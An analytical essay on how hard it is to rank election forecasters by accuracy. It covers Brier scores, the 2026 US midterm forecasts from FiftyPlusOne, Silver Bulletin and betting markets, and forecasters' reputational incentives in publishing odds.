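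### How long it would take to rank forecasters

Grimmer and colleagues calculated how many presidential elections it would take to tell forecasters apart. They assumed that elections are independent and that nothing about politics or polling changes from one to the next, which makes the task easier than it really is.

One test compares a forecaster with a pundit who picks winners by tossing a coin. FiveThirtyEight called three of the four presidential winners from 2008 to 2020. If its true accuracy is 75%, it would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of calling more winners than the pundit. At 95% accuracy it would need six elections, and at 55% it would need 559.

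They then graded forecasters on their probabilities instead of on whether they picked the winner. Suppose the favourite has an 89% chance in every election, the chance FiveThirtyEight gave Joe Biden at the end of the 2020 campaign, and one forecaster always says 89%. After seven elections, this forecaster has a 95% chance of a better Brier score than someone who always says 50%. Reaching the same 95% chance against a rival who always says 85% takes 647 elections, or 2,588 years.

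If favourites have an 89% chance of winning, it takes many elections for a forecaster who says 89% to reliably outscore one who says 85%. The forecaster at 89% scores better if favourites win more than 87% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. Over n elections, the share won by favourites has a standard deviation of √(0.89 × 0.11 / n). For the forecaster at 89% to have a 95% chance of scoring better, the two points between 87% and 89% must equal about 1.64 standard deviations, which takes roughly 660 elections.

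Grimmer and colleagues report the same waiting times for average absolute error, which leaves the gap unsquared, but this must be a mistake. Unlike squared error, absolute error favours the bolder forecaster, even one who exaggerates, whenever favourites win more than half the time. The forecaster at 89% would need only three elections to beat the rival at 85%, but would lose just as quickly to someone who always said 99%.

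To find out how much state results help, they took FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and drew 1,000 elections from it. They compared a forecaster who knew the true model with four published forecasts, each repeated unchanged in every election. The table gives the number of elections before the better forecaster's advantage reliably shows:

| Rival forecast | Using Brier scores for the states | Using the average error in electoral votes |
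|---|---|---|
| The Cycle | 17 | 653 |
| The Economist | 21 | over 1,000 |
| PredictIt (a betting market) | 22 | 44 |
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 14 | 39 |

Someone who simply reused FiveThirtyEight's 2016 odds for every later election could therefore go undetected for 56 years.

It takes 2,588 years to tell a forecast of 89% from one of 85% because the two are almost the same, and a reader who relies on the worse one is little worse off. Choosing the wrong forecaster matters more when forecasts differ widely, but it then takes less time to tell which is better.

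Grimmer and colleagues also compared forecasts from polls with forecasts from fundamentals. From 2008 to 2020, the last poll-based forecasts missed the two-party vote by 0.9 points on average, and the average fundamentals forecast missed by 1.0. Polls did better in 2008 and 2012, and fundamentals in 2016 and 2020. The fundamentals forecasts' accuracy is impressive because they came out weeks or months earlier. But Grimmer and colleagues compared individual poll-based forecasts with an average of at least ten fundamentals forecasts a year, and averaging cancels some of their errors. They also say that four elections can't settle which kind of forecast is more accurate.

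### What vote shares add

The obvious reply to this argument is that forecasters predict not only a winner but also vote shares, with ranges, for the country and each state. The table supports part of this reply, since 21 elections are enough to distinguish The Economist's forecast from the true model using state results, while 1,000 are not enough using national electoral votes.

Vote shares can reveal even more. Suppose two forecasters both expect a candidate to win by five points. One uses a standard deviation of one point and the other uses four, so they give the candidate almost a 100% chance and an 89% chance of winning. The candidate wins by one point. If we score only their win probabilities, the confident forecaster did slightly better. But under a normal curve, a four-point miss is about 450 times as likely with the larger standard deviation, so the margin is strong evidence against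 the smaller one. Similarly, the 2016 election alone was enough to show that Sam Wang had allowed for too little polling error.

A forecaster who says that drift over the last 100 days before the vote has a standard deviation of three points can also check that figure against how far the polls actually moved. Each campaign gives only one such movement at the national level, but records from hundreds of elections in other countries help to show how much drift is normal.

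Comparing forecasts with vote shares can quickly show that a forecaster is badly overconfident, but it won't reliably rank several competent ones. Grimmer and colleagues point out that a forecaster can do better in the average state and still do worse at predicting the president, because a few large swing states decide the outcome.

### The midterms of 2026

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They took 56 of the 100 Senate seats (ABC News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*, 2026). After a recount in Minnesota on 3 December, they had 260 of the 435 House seats, with 218 needed for a majority. Two Louisiana runoffs were still to come on 12 December (ABC News, *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota US House district following recount*, 2026).

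Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, compared the final odds of a Democratic majority. Polymarket and Kalshi are betting markets:

| Forecaster or market | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist | 93% | about 50% |

Morris was grading his own site's forecast. He ranked it first on the House and second on the Senate. Overall, on six measures of accuracy, he ranked it second to Silver Bulletin. He also wrote that very small differences in modeling could have put any of the forecasters on top.

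The Brier scores for control of each chamber add no information to the table. Each score covers a single event, so whoever gave the winner the highest probability always comes first. On the House, FiftyPlusOne scored 0.0003 and Decision Desk HQ, which gave the Democrats an 84% chance, scored 0.026. If the Republicans had kept the House, FiftyPlusOne would have scored 0.96 and Decision Desk HQ 0.71.

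One result can still provide some evidence. Silver's 82% chance of a Democratic Senate was 1.64 times The Economist's 50%. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to have the right odds should now favour Silver by about 62 to 38. The same calculation for the House favours FiftyPlusOne over Decision Desk HQ by 54 to 46.

Scores also varied greatly with the time left before the vote. In late August, Silver's model gave the Democrats a 56.8% chance of winning the Senate, which scores 0.19, while his final forecast of 82% scores 0.03.

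Morris also compared FiftyPlusOne with the markets over a longer period. From late May to election day, FiftyPlusOne gave the Democrats an average chance of 89% in the House, against 87% on Polymarket and 84% on Kalshi. In the Senate, the averages were 57%, 52% and 51%. From 1 August, FiftyPlusOne scored better than Kalshi on all 95 days in both chambers. It scored better than Polymarket every day in the Senate and on 93 days in the House.

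Those 95 days of forecasts cover only one result per chamber, and the two results weren't independent, because the same national swing helped to decide both. If the Senate odds had stayed at their averages, FiftyPlusOne would have scored 0.18 and Polymarket 0.23. If the Democrats had fallen short, the same odds would have scored 0.32 for FiftyPlusOne and 0.27 for Polymarket, and Polymarket, rather than FiftyPlusOne, would have had the better score on nearly every day.

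A strong national result has the same effect on individual races. Suppose one forecaster gives the Democrats a 60% chance in each of 20 close races and another gives them 50%. If a national swing helps the Democrats win 16 of the races, the first forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.20 and the second gets 0.25 (lower is better). If the swing goes the other way and the Democrats win eight, the first scores 0.28 and the second still scores 0.25. The 20 races mostly test whether the forecaster leaned towards the party that the swing favoured.

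A few votes can also make a large difference to a score based on who won. In the Minnesota district with the recount, the Democrat won by 317 votes out of about 325,000. A forecaster who had given him a 30% chance would score 0.49, but if 159 voters had switched sides, the score would have been 0.09.

The size of the Democratic victory is a harder test of the odds than the victory itself. On election day, *US midterms 2026* (Fisher, 2026) reported that the ElectIt team estimated a Democratic lead of 8.8 points on the generic ballot, close to the average of the other major forecasters. Both ElectIt and FiftyPlusOne estimated that the Democrats needed to win the popular vote by about four points to take half the House seats. Later counts had the Democrats on course to win by about 14 points, so the forecasts of their lead were about five points too low.

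Morris had written that morning that the Republicans could hold the House only if the polls missed by more than they ever had, according to Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026). The polls then missed in the Democrats' favour, by enough that the same miss the other way would have left control of the House close to a toss-up.

Suppose two forecasters both expected the Democrats to win by 8.8 points and thought they needed four to take the House. A 98% chance then implies a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, and an 84% chance implies about 4.8. A five-point miss is nearly three times as likely under the more cautious forecast, even though the confident one has the better Brier score. This check is rough because forecasters had different expected margins and modeled each district separately, but it suggests that the House result made the most confident odds look better than they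 were.

The Senate result was also outside the scenarios that Morris described on election morning. He estimated that the Democrats would win 54 seats if the polls were as wrong as in the midterms of 2018 and 2022, and 50 if they missed as they had in recent presidential years.

### Forecasts and betting markets

The New York Times published its own evaluation on 6 November. It found that prediction markets "performed no better than election forecasts" for most of the race, but did better near election day as polls and forecasts became stale (Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026)). Morris (2026) adds in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* that the evaluation covered individual races from 90 days before the vote and ranked FiftyPlusOne first among forecasting models over the whole campaign.

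The Times had no stake in FiftyPlusOne, so its ranking is more persuasive than Morris's own. However, the races the Times graded all shared the national swing that helped forecasters who leaned towards the Democrats. FiftyPlusOne's model assumed a swing against the president's party, which probably helped its summer forecasts. In the same post, Morris claims that FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate on control of both chambers, although his earlier comparison put Silver Bulletin ahead on the Senate.

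In 2026 the betting markets had their largest advantage over forecasters at the end of the campaign, perhaps because traders could respond at once to news and early voting while forecasters waited for new polls. This timing is surprising because the usual argument for markets is that traders can anticipate things that early polls miss, such as voters returning to their party or reacting to the economy. That should help most when the election is far away.

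Older evidence also gives little support for relying on markets long before the vote. In Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien's 2008 study, polls adjusted for the time left before the vote were slightly more accurate than prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets. Erikson and Wlezien (2012), in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, add that bettors could have profited by following the adjusted polls. They also found that prices overstated underdogs' chances. Throughout most of Bill Clinton's two winning campaigns, the Iowa market gave his opponents a better chance of catching up than the polls justified.

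For the same paper, Erikson and Wlezien collected betting odds from the end of 30 presidential campaigns. Between 1880 and 1932, before scientific polling, the odds had a correlation of 0.96 with the vote, and bettors picked the wrong winner only in 1916. From 1936 to 2008 the correlation was 0.65, and traders got the popular-vote winner wrong in 1948, 1976 and 2000. Once Erikson and Wlezien took account of the final polls, market prices added nothing to the prediction. Traders seem to have followed the polls even when the polls were wrong. In 1948 they priced Thomas Dewey, who lost to Harry Truman, at 89 cents on the dollar.

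All those prices come from the last days or weeks of a campaign, so they can't show how markets perform months ahead. Erikson and Wlezien also mention a more favourable study by David Rothschild, which used state races in 2008 and corrected the prices for bias before comparing them with forecasts based on polls.

Long-range prices need such a correction partly because a bet ties up money. A trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere won't pay more than about 98 cents for a ticket that is certain to pay $1 in six months, unless the market pays interest. A price of 87 cents in May may therefore mean that traders believe the chance is closer to 89%, which would remove the average gap between Polymarket and FiftyPlusOne on the House.

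Markets and forecasts aren't independent, because traders read the forecasts. Yglesias noted in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?* (September 2026) that the markets were perhaps slightly less favourable to the Democrats than Silver's model and didn't seem to add much to the polls. If traders start from published forecasts, equal accuracy doesn't show that markets would do as well without them.

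Press reports on market accuracy mostly concern the last days of a campaign. Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, reported the day after the midterms that markets had largely beaten late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. But these were selected races, and market prices already include the information in the polls. Four days earlier, Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) had quoted a Wall Street Journal report on surprise results in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. A few upsets or correct calls are not enough to judge the markets, since candidates priced at 20 cents should win one time in five.

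### Reputation and the published odds

The Brier score encourages honesty on average, but forecasters also care about attention, sales and blame, so they may publish odds that differ from what they believe.

Forecasters who compete to finish first have a reason to publish bolder odds than they believe. Suppose five forecasters all believe that a party has an 80% chance, but four publish 80% and the fifth publishes 95%. The fifth has a worse expected score (0.18 against 0.16, where lower is better) but finishes first whenever the party wins, which is four times in five. A new site has more to gain from this than an established one. FiftyPlusOne was in its first year in 2026, and Morris's post about the Times ranking also advertises the site's forecast data to financial firms and political campaigns. That doesn't mean he exaggerated the odds, and Silver's 96% for the House was almost the same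 as his.

Fear of embarrassment, by contrast, pushes forecasters toward less confident odds. Suppose a forecaster believes that a candidate has a 93% chance of winning. If the candidate wins, few readers will care whether the published figure was 93% or 80%. If the candidate loses, the forecaster will look much wiser for having published 80%. Publishing 80% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.017, a small penalty for reducing the risk of being remembered for a bad miss. The contrast between FiveThirtyEight's 71% and Princeton's 93% for Hillary Clinton in 2016 gave later forecasters a reason to be careful. Andrew Gelman similarly wondered whether working for FiveThirtyEight made forecasters more cautious.

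Past results do little to discourage either habit. A forecaster who believes the chance is 89% could publish 85% for centuries before Brier scores reliably revealed the difference. Traders have a more immediate reason to be honest, because they lose money on average when they bet at odds they don't believe. But the companies that run the markets profit from a reputation for accuracy, just as forecasters do.

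Early odds get even less scrutiny than final ones, because people mostly remember what a forecaster said on the last day. Forecasters can publish striking odds in the spring to attract attention, or odds near 50% to avoid criticism, and revise them before anyone checks. When they grade themselves afterwards, they can choose among several dates, two chambers, hundreds of races and six measures of accuracy, so most competent forecasters can find a comparison that puts them near the top. Forecasters could prevent this by announcing before the campaign which races, dates and measures they will use.
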